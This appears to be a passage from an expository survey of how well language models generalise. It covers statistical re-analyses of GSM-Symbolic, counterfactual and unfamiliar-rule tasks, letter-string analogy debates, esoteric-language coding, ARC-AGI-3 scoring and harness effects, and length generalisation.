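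A tester can estimate such errors without a formula by *resampling*. A computer draws at random from the 100 templates 100 times, allowing repeats, and takes all the questions from each template drawn. It then calculates the drop, and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The computer draws whole templates because drawing single questions would again treat the variants as independent.

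### The re-evaluation with a mixed model

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, combined these methods. They ran 20 of the 25 models again on the 100 original questions and the 5,000 variants. All 20 are open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each one they fitted a *generalised linear mixed model*, a statistical formula that predicts whether an answer will be right:

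$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1\mid \text{Id})$$

- **Correct** is 1 if the language model answered the question correctly and 0 if it did not.
- **Variant** is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. Its coefficient measures the effect of the change.
- **Id** is the number of the template. The term (1 | Id) gives every template its own starting level of difficulty, called a *random intercept*.

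Written out, with $p$ as the probability of a correct answer and $V$ as the value of Variant, the formula for a question from template $t$ is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. $u_t$ is the random intercept. Researchers usually report the effect of the change as an *odds ratio*, $e^{\beta_1}$, where 1 means no effect. For Phi-3.5-mini it is 0.33. If the model has a 90% chance of solving an original question (odds of 9 to 1), it has about a 75% chance of solving a variant (odds of about 3 to 1).

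The templates differ a great deal in difficulty. For Phi-3.5-mini, $\sigma$ is 2.9, so a template one standard deviation easier than one with a 50% success rate has a success rate of 95%. An analysis that ignored the templates would treat all this variation as noise between independent questions.

Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates 2,000 times and refitted the formula each time. Eight of the 20 models, listed in the table, had a significant drop (p < 0.05). The table's last column comes from a second analysis that also accounts for the size of the numbers.

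| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
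| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B (fine-tuned) | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

If none of the 20 models had a real drop, a threshold of 0.05 would still flag one of them on average. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop is significant.

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much less common than Mirzadeh and colleagues implied. This is a fair criticism of claims about individual models, but it doesn't show that the other 12 are unaffected. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points and missed the significance threshold (p = 0.078), while Mathstral lost 6.9 and met it. A test with 100 original questions will often miss a real loss of this size. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average loss across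 all 20 was 5.3 points. These results aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals and many of the models are related. If those originals happen to be easier than their variants, all the models will tend to do worse on the variants, whether or not they have memorised anything.

### Larger numbers

The originals are probably easier. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template for the toy problem sets the total between 100 and 500, so it cannot produce the original question, which has 62 toys. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 added the first three to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 to get −80, and answered that the problem contained an error.

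Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{original}}(x) - F_{\text{variant}}(x)\right|$$

They found $D = 0.12$, which means that at some size, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but it overstates the evidence because the test treats numbers from the same template as independent. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers does not increase significantly, based on the number of digits in the answers, though they acknowledged that three-digit answers had become more common.

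To find out whether size matters, Długosz and colleagues calculated a digit load for every question, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

Making a number ten times as large adds one to the load. The original toy problem has a load of 5.1, and the variant with 238 toys has a load of 7.4. The second analysis adds load to the formula, so Variant captures only the effect that the size of the numbers does not explain. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so the larger numbers in the 238-toy variant would cut the odds roughly in half.

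Four of the eight models did significantly worse with larger numbers. After the analysis controlled for number size, the effect of the change was no longer significant in three of those four or in Gemma 2B. However, Gemma 2B's odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of its estimated drop remained. Phi-3.5-mini's moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers seem to account for about half of its drop. The measure of number size is also crude, since it ignores fractions, numbers written as words and the kind of calculation required.

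Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic of one model, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, by extracting the equations from its solutions. 98.9% of the equations were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution has four equations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, this difference would account for about two points of the model's reported eight-point drop in accuracy.

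### Prompt format as a rival explanation

A model may also react to the layout of a prompt rather than to the mathematics. Sclar and colleagues (2024), cited by Długosz and colleagues, showed that superficial format changes can alter scores drastically in models of any family or size. A failure on a reworded question could therefore reflect this general instability rather than memorisation of the original question.

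Instability should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, whereas memorisation should make scores higher on the original questions than on the variants. GSM-Symbolic uses the same prompt for both sets, so the format can cause a gap only if it affects one set more than the other.

Długosz and colleagues tested the eight models with four other prompts. One rewords the solutions in the eight worked examples and drops the phrase "Let's think step by step". Another divides each solution into what is given, what to find and how to solve it. The last two ask for a short Python program, one with these sections and one without. A computer runs the program, so the model doesn't have to do the sums. The table shows five models' scores on the originals and the variants.

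| Model | Standard prompt | Reworded | With sections | Python, no sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 → 75.1 | 73.0 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 77.7 | 75.0 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

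Five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of the four new prompts. Large numbers had no significant effect on any model when a computer did the calculations.

Phi-2 is the clearest case. It does much worse on variants when it has to calculate, but not when it only has to write the program. This suggests that it can usually work out which steps to take and mainly has trouble with arithmetic. The format can also have a large effect. When the worked examples were worded differently, Llama 3 8B's score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%, and many of its answers were empty. By comparison, it lost only about eight points on the variants.

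For Mathstral and Gemma 2 9B, the drop was significant only with the standard prompt, and it stayed significant after controlling for large numbers. Długosz and colleagues see no explanation for these two models' results except patterns learned from the training data. This pattern would make sense if the models had seen GSM8K questions in this widely used format. But the researchers concede that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same results in the five models that had no significant drop under any new prompt.

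Their account of Gemma 2B is less convincing. They suggest that the sections helped the model match each number to its object. Its score on the variants rose from 10.9% with the reworded prompt to 14.5% with sections, but the gap closed mostly because its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%. With 100 originals, that nine-point fall could easily be chance.

Długosz and colleagues also got scores that differed from those of Mirzadeh and colleagues by up to 22 points on the original questions and up to 27 points on the variants. They attribute the differences to later model versions and small details of the prompt, such as stray spaces. The largest gap is for Llama 3 8B, the model involved in the suspected copying error, so that error probably explains it.

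Długosz and colleagues re-evaluated models only on the basic variants, not on the harder versions with extra steps or the versions with an irrelevant clause. They also left out OpenAI's models and all models released since the original study.

### The Alice in Wonderland problems

A problem that needs almost no arithmetic avoids the trouble with large numbers. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. With three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Changing the numbers leaves the difficulty the same, since the model only has to add one.

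Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, tested a range of models on such problems without giving them solved examples. Most models did well on some versions and badly on others, though every version has the same structure and difficulty. Many scored close to zero overall despite high scores on standard benchmarks, and they often gave confident, plausible explanations for their wrong answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions.

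Nezhurina et al. also used control problems of a similar form to check whether the failures came from trouble reading the sentences or handling the numbers. The models' results indicate that they did not. This evidence is easier to interpret than GSM-Symbolic's, where the variants differ from the originals in more than one respect, but it is also much narrower. We may learn little about arithmetic problems in general from a family puzzle in which people often forget to count Alice herself, and a model may learn the trick once the puzzle is well known.

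Nezhurina et al. suggest that leaked test questions could explain why the same models do well on standard benchmarks. Their experiment is consistent with this but does not establish it, because a model could be genuinely good at most school mathematics but weak at reasoning about this kind of family relationship.

### When an added clause might matter

The irrelevant clauses produced by far the largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic, and sampling error cannot explain them. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse with the extra clause. It is still unclear whether the clauses are really irrelevant, which matters because an invariance test depends on the tester being right that the answer stays the same.

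In the kiwi example, the detail about size is irrelevant because small kiwis still count as kiwis. Another problem from Mirzadeh and colleagues asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give a few of each away. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question makes the comparison conditional on it. o1-mini and o1-preview took the donated items into account.

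*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic (2026)* reports a March 2026 re-run with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, the accuracy losses were similar to those in the original study. The experimenters then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only the 117 questions that passed. On those, the losses shrank to between 0 and 2 points, and none differed significantly from zero.

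One clause that passed mentions a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller order, while one that failed mentions that the items "were on sale for €12 each" last month. The distinction is not always obvious. Claude Opus kept 36% of the same clauses that GPT-5.5 judged, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two models agreed only moderately better than chance. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection.

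This is fairly strong evidence that ambiguity caused much of the loss in these models, but weaker evidence that they can ignore anything irrelevant. With 117 questions and an accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about two points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. The filter may also favour the models, because a language model selected the clauses and may have kept those that language models can easily ignore. Using human judges who had not seen any model's answers would avoid this problem, as would using clauses whose irrelevance follows from the wording of the question.

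An example in the original study comes close to that standard. Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the model must work out what he should pay now. The problem includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The word "now" makes that detail irrelevant, but o1-preview took 10% off. That model dates from 2024, while the newest one in the re-run, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026.

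## Tasks with unfamiliar rules

The variants of GSM8K problems have new names, numbers or clauses, but the rules of arithmetic stay the same. A tester can also change the rules, so that a memorised procedure gives a wrong answer. Either the prompt states an unusual rule for the model to apply, or the model has to work out the rule from a few examples or by acting and observing the results.

### Familiar tasks with one altered rule

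Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used the first design on 11 tasks. They treat a task as a function $f_w$ that maps an input $x$ to an output under conditions $w$. An ordinary test presents new values of $x$ under the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues instead made the conditions $w$ less common and stated the change in the prompt.

Their simplest task is adding two-digit numbers, which they tried in base 9 among others. Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 35, start with the units. 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three units, so write 3 and carry 1. The nines then give 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. Converting to ordinary numbers confirms it:

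$$27_9+35_9=(2\times 9+7)+(3\times 9+5)=25+32=57=6\times 9+3=63_9$$

In base 10 the same digits give 62, because twelve is one ten and two units. The steps are the same in both bases, apart from when to carry. A model that has learned addition as a general procedure should add correctly in both, but one that has learned only the base-10 version will tend to answer 62 in both.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model did not understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check*, a much easier question whose answer depends on which rule applies. For base 9, the model had to name the number that follows a given one, such as 30 after 28.

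The table shows results for GPT-4, in its version from March 2023, with an instruction to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting what a Python program returns | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
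| Giving the coordinates of objects in a room | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Finding the third card in the game SET | Opposite rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 did worse under every altered rule. The checks of whether it understood the rules suggest that misunderstanding explains little of this. In chess, it always gave the correct starting positions for the knights and bishops, but its accuracy in judging openings was barely above chance. Misunderstanding may explain more of the weaker models' errors. GPT-3.5 scored 9.8% on base-9 addition and passed only 77% of the checks.

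Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. The results with solved examples in the prompt fit this conclusion. With 16 examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. The examples removed about four fifths of the original gap in base 9. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remains, but GPT-4 could do most of the base-9 additions when the prompt included worked examples.

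The drop in the logic task is small, perhaps because a model can undo the change. If the altered premises replace dogs with headphones, the model can swap the dogs back in and solve the familiar version. Base 9 arithmetic has no workaround this simple. All of these models date from early 2023, before reasoning models, so the percentages don't show how current systems would score.

### The dispute over letter strings

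Letter-string analogies, a similar test, led to a longer debate. In one problem, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the task is to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave these and other analogy problems to GPT-3 and to people. GPT-3 matched or beat the people in most settings, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had learned to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

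Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting training data, so they put a made-up alphabet in the prompt, beginning *x y l k w b f z t n j r*. Here, *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, because *w* comes after *k*. By the same rule, *f z t n* becomes *f z t j*, whereas a solver using the ordinary alphabet would write *f z t o*. GPT-3 did worse on these problems than on ones with the ordinary alphabet.

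Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models got much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, so they seemed to understand the new order.

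The difference between people and models was smaller on harder problems. People and models did badly when the second string was also longer than the first, in reverse order, or both. With three such complications, people averaged 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an early version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to convert letters into positions by counting, which language models are known to do badly. If so, the models failed at counting and may still have been capable of the analogical reasoning.

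When GPT-4 could write and run code, it chose by itself to use code to find the positions of letters, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people. Without code, it did significantly worse. Its correct answers usually came with a correct explanation of the rule. Of its wrong answers, 46% followed another valid rule, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

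This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle. GPT-4 could reason in writing before answering when it used code, which alone might have helped, whereas the prompt without code told it to give only the answer. The comparison also covers a single shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 attempted only 120 problems with code.

The counting explanation also fits some of the problems in Webb and colleagues' reply better than others. Half of them require moving two places along the alphabet, which takes a little counting. But in the other half, the solver mostly needs to find a letter's neighbour in a list printed in the prompt, which Lewis and Mitchell had found models could usually do.

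Part of the disagreement is about what the test should measure. A tester interested only in analogies would let the model count with a tool, as an algebra test might allow a calculator. But a tester who wants to know how the model will cope with an unfamiliar system of symbols would treat a mistake in position as a failure, unless the model will also have the tool when people use it.

### Programming in rare languages

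*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on larger systems of stated rules, namely programming languages. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Five models had to solve them in five *esoteric* languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles and hardly anyone uses. In Shakespeare, for example, programs take the form of dialogue in a play. Any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in each of these languages. The prompt included the language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six of its tests.

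The best models solved every problem in Python. The table compares this with the best score of any model in each esoteric language, first from the documentation alone and then with any of the five methods that Sharma and Chopra tried. The methods included solved examples and up to five rounds of corrections after running the program.

| Language | Repositories tagged on GitHub | Best score from documentation | Best score with any method |
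|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The repository counts are a proxy for the amount of training data, which the developers do not publish. The highest score was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4, which solved nine of 80 problems with feedback from the interpreter. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised the average over all models and languages only slightly, from about 1.3% to 1.5% according to the published scores, although the paper's text gives the gain as 0.8 points.

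Examples help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% on Pyth, a compressed relative of Python.

Python is more familiar than Brainfuck, but it is also much easier to write. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and they change memory cells by one at a time. To print the letter A, a program must bring a cell to 65, the letter's character code, while Python needs one short line. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages they test are hard by design as well as rare.

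The scores suggest that a lack of training data explains only part of the fall from 100% to 11%. Models did at least as well in Befunge-98 as in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has about 24 times as many repositories, and they solved a few problems in Shakespeare but none in Whitespace. The counts are too small for the exact order to mean much, but the fall measures the languages' difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity.

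### Intelligence as efficient learning

In the second design, the prompt does not contain the rule. Linguistics olympiads have long set puzzles like this, giving contestants a few translated sentences from a language they do not know and asking them to infer enough grammar to translate more. *Evaluating Systematic Linguistic Reasoning in Large Language Models via Linguistics Olympiad Problems* (Stefanova and Georgiev, 2026) proposes a similar test using languages with little text online, such as Nivkh and Burushaski. Experts would mark the explanation as well as the answer, because a model can guess a translation from surface patterns without finding the rule.

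In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet made the most influential argument for such tests. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Skill alone is a poor measure on this view, because enough practice can produce it. If one person needs 100 games to reach a certain level at chess and another needs 10,000, they end up playing equally well, but the first learned far more from each game. Similarly, a language model trained on millions of mathematics problems may be very skilled at mathematics, but its score does not measure how quickly it would learn something else.

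Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark to apply this definition. He also co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the series. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to act to discover what the controls do and what the goal is.

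Four features connect the puzzles to the definition:

- Every puzzle has its own rule, so that remembering the solution to another one is of little use.
- The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so that nobody gains much from having read more.
- ARC Prize reports leading scores only on sets of puzzles that it keeps from the public.
- People try the puzzles first, to make sure that someone without special training can solve them.

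Human testing of the ARC puzzles has become more thorough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people attempted the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is therefore solvable by people, but an average person would not necessarily solve all of them.

Only ARC-AGI-3 includes efficiency in its score. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best player sets the human baseline.

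If the baseline player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

A model scores 1% if it takes 100 actions where the person took 10. It gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the person, and later levels carry more weight. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

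This formula makes the percentages easy to misread. A player who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the same score for the average human tester on the public games. A model that scores 48% may have solved every level at an ordinary human pace, or it may have solved about half of them very efficiently and failed the rest.

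### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, every leading model scored below 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%. Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model.

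By then, the top scores on the older versions were close to the maximum. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Claude Opus 5's scores as 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90% on both, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. That gap exaggerates how much harder the ARC-AGI-3 games were for the model, because only ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves.

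### One model with two scores

On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a different harness (the software around the model).

The Standard harness treats all models alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and *compacts* long conversations by replacing older parts with a summary. Higher reasoning effort lets the model think for longer.

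| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness.

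OpenAI had described the likely reason in July. The games test learning from experience, but the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of its moves and some short notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the model lost the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

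A harness can also do part of the solving. Researchers at Duke University wrote one by hand for a game they knew, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game with it. The strategy had come from the researchers, and it did not transfer to an unfamiliar game, where the same set-up scored 0%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, as long as the settings and the cost are clear. He acknowledges that models then run under different conditions, which makes comparisons between companies less exact.

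A score such as Astra's 62.7% measures a model and its harness together. Astra's 99.9% is the relevant score for a developer who will use the adapter's settings anyway. The Next Web argues that 62.7% is the right figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both come from the Standard harness. Many reports, including The Next Web's own first one, had compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

Scores also depend on which games are used. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard's hidden ones. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol comes from the public games, so part of its apparent lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, is probably due to the easier set.

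### When a new kind of puzzle becomes familiar

Hiding the puzzles prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on puzzles of the same type. Much of CLIP's success on sketches came from training on images of the same type. ARC-AGI-3's format is public, so anyone can write or generate similar games.

ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's jump to better reasoning, noting that the model translated games into algebraic notation and solved five that no model had solved before. The Decoder points out that the format was public before Opus 5 was released, so Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, rewarding exploration and recovery from mistakes. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

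On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and was statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the genre, but his benchmark cannot show what Anthropic trained on. One private benchmark is also weak evidence, especially where the claim rests on single games.

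A model that improved by practising on thousands of similar games would still be better at new games of that type, and its owner might not care why. But by Chollet's definition, the practice should count against it. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes within a game and leaves out its training, so a model that practised on a million games can get the same score as one that practised on none. The formula measures how efficiently the trained model learns a game, which is narrower than the efficiency Chollet had in mind. The human players have practised too, since many people have played video games for years.

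ARC Prize has responded by introducing a new format when models master the old one. Each format is unfamiliar only at first, so the most informative scores come from models finished before its release. Those models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, though the harness may have lowered their scores. Later scores are much higher, but the developers of those models could have prepared for the test.

### Separating unfamiliar from difficult

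An unfamiliar task may simply be harder than the familiar one. Wu and colleagues discuss this for another of their tasks, in which GPT-4 had to name the *n*th note of a well-known melody. It scored 64.3% in the usual key and 44.9% in other keys. A musician might recall the melody in its usual key and then shift the note, so part of the drop could come from this extra step.

Testing people on both versions helps separate the two explanations. Lewis and Mitchell did this with digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one blank cell that the solver fills in by inferring the pattern. The blank is always at the bottom right in the original puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random cell in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

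| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The useful quantity is how much more the model loses than people do:

$$(M_{\text{original}}-M_{\text{altered}})-(H_{\text{original}}-H_{\text{altered}})$$

where $M$ is the model's accuracy and $H$ that of people. For the moved blank, this is 33.3 − (−5.6), or about 39 points. For the symbols it is less than one point. Moving the blank did not make the puzzle harder for people, so general difficulty is a poor explanation for GPT-4's loss. Counting is not an obvious one either, since GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine positions when Lewis and Mitchell checked. With the blank at the end, the answer simply continues the text, which may suit a model trained to predict what comes next.

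Human scores depend on who takes part, so a claim that a model beats people can change with the choice of participants. Lewis and Mitchell's participants, recruited online, did better on the simplest letter strings than the 57 students Webb and colleagues had tested. Hodel and West used human results to confirm that their problems made sense, not as a standard for GPT-3 to reach.

A human baseline is also limited because people have habits too. Most people would probably be slower and less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, even if base 9 were no harder in itself, because they have spent their lives using base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could do such tasks given enough time, but they did not test this.

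Comparing several altered rules avoids the problem because it needs no human standard. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common in text because programmers use them. GPT-4 scored 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, against 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16. Base 16 should be the most awkward of the four because it has six extra digits, written as letters, but GPT-4 did best in it. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than difficulty.

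The compass task offers similar tentative evidence. When Wu and colleagues rotated the directions by 180°, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9%, but Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%. The altered task cannot have been very hard in itself, since PaLM-2 did so well on it despite being weaker on the usual version.

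## Longer and more complex problems than those trained on

Adding in base 9 changes the rule of a task. A tester can also keep the rule and make the problems bigger. Someone who knows the school method for adding two-digit numbers can add forty-digit numbers by repeating the same steps more times. A model that has learned the method should manage this too, but one that has learned something specific to the problem sizes in its training should fail on larger problems. *Length generalisation* means correct performance on inputs or solutions longer than those in training.

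### Building the test

The tester picks a task whose rule can generate problems of any size, trains a model on sizes up to some limit, and tests it on larger ones. A program checks the answers, since long solutions are tedious to check by hand. The tester also needs new problems from within the training range. If a model trained on lengths up to 100 fails at 80, it never learned the task properly, and its failure at 200 is weak evidence about its ability to extrapolate.

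"Longer" can refer to the input, the solution or the chain of steps between them, and these don't have to grow together.

| Task | Input | Solution | Steps that depend on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a string | 1,000 symbols | 1,000 symbols | None, since the solver can look up each symbol separately |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of 1s | 1,000 digits | One word | Up to 999, if the solver keeps a running result |
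| Solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 10 discs | A few lines | 1,023 moves | Nearly all, since each move changes the position |
| Solve a word problem with 15 chained calculations | A paragraph | One number | 14 |

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built a test of the last kind. A program draws a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story, for example about the animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations in the graph sets the difficulty. They pretrained a small model (100 million parameters) only on problems with 2 to 10 operations and tested it on problems with up to 20. An answer counted only if every step in the written solution was also right. Given 128 attempts, the model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20.

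They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different depths. After training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped much less, because reinforcement learning needs problems that the model sometimes solves.

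Outsiders don't know how long or complex the problems in a commercial model's training data were. They can test the model on longer and more complex problems until its accuracy falls, but the fall alone doesn't show that these problems exceed those in the training data.

### Why transformers can depend on length

A transformer computes each new token from a weighted mixture of information about earlier tokens, a process called *attention*. To take order into account, it needs a *position encoding*, a signal that gives each token's place in the sequence. In RoPE, the most common type, position affects the attention between two tokens only through the distance between them.

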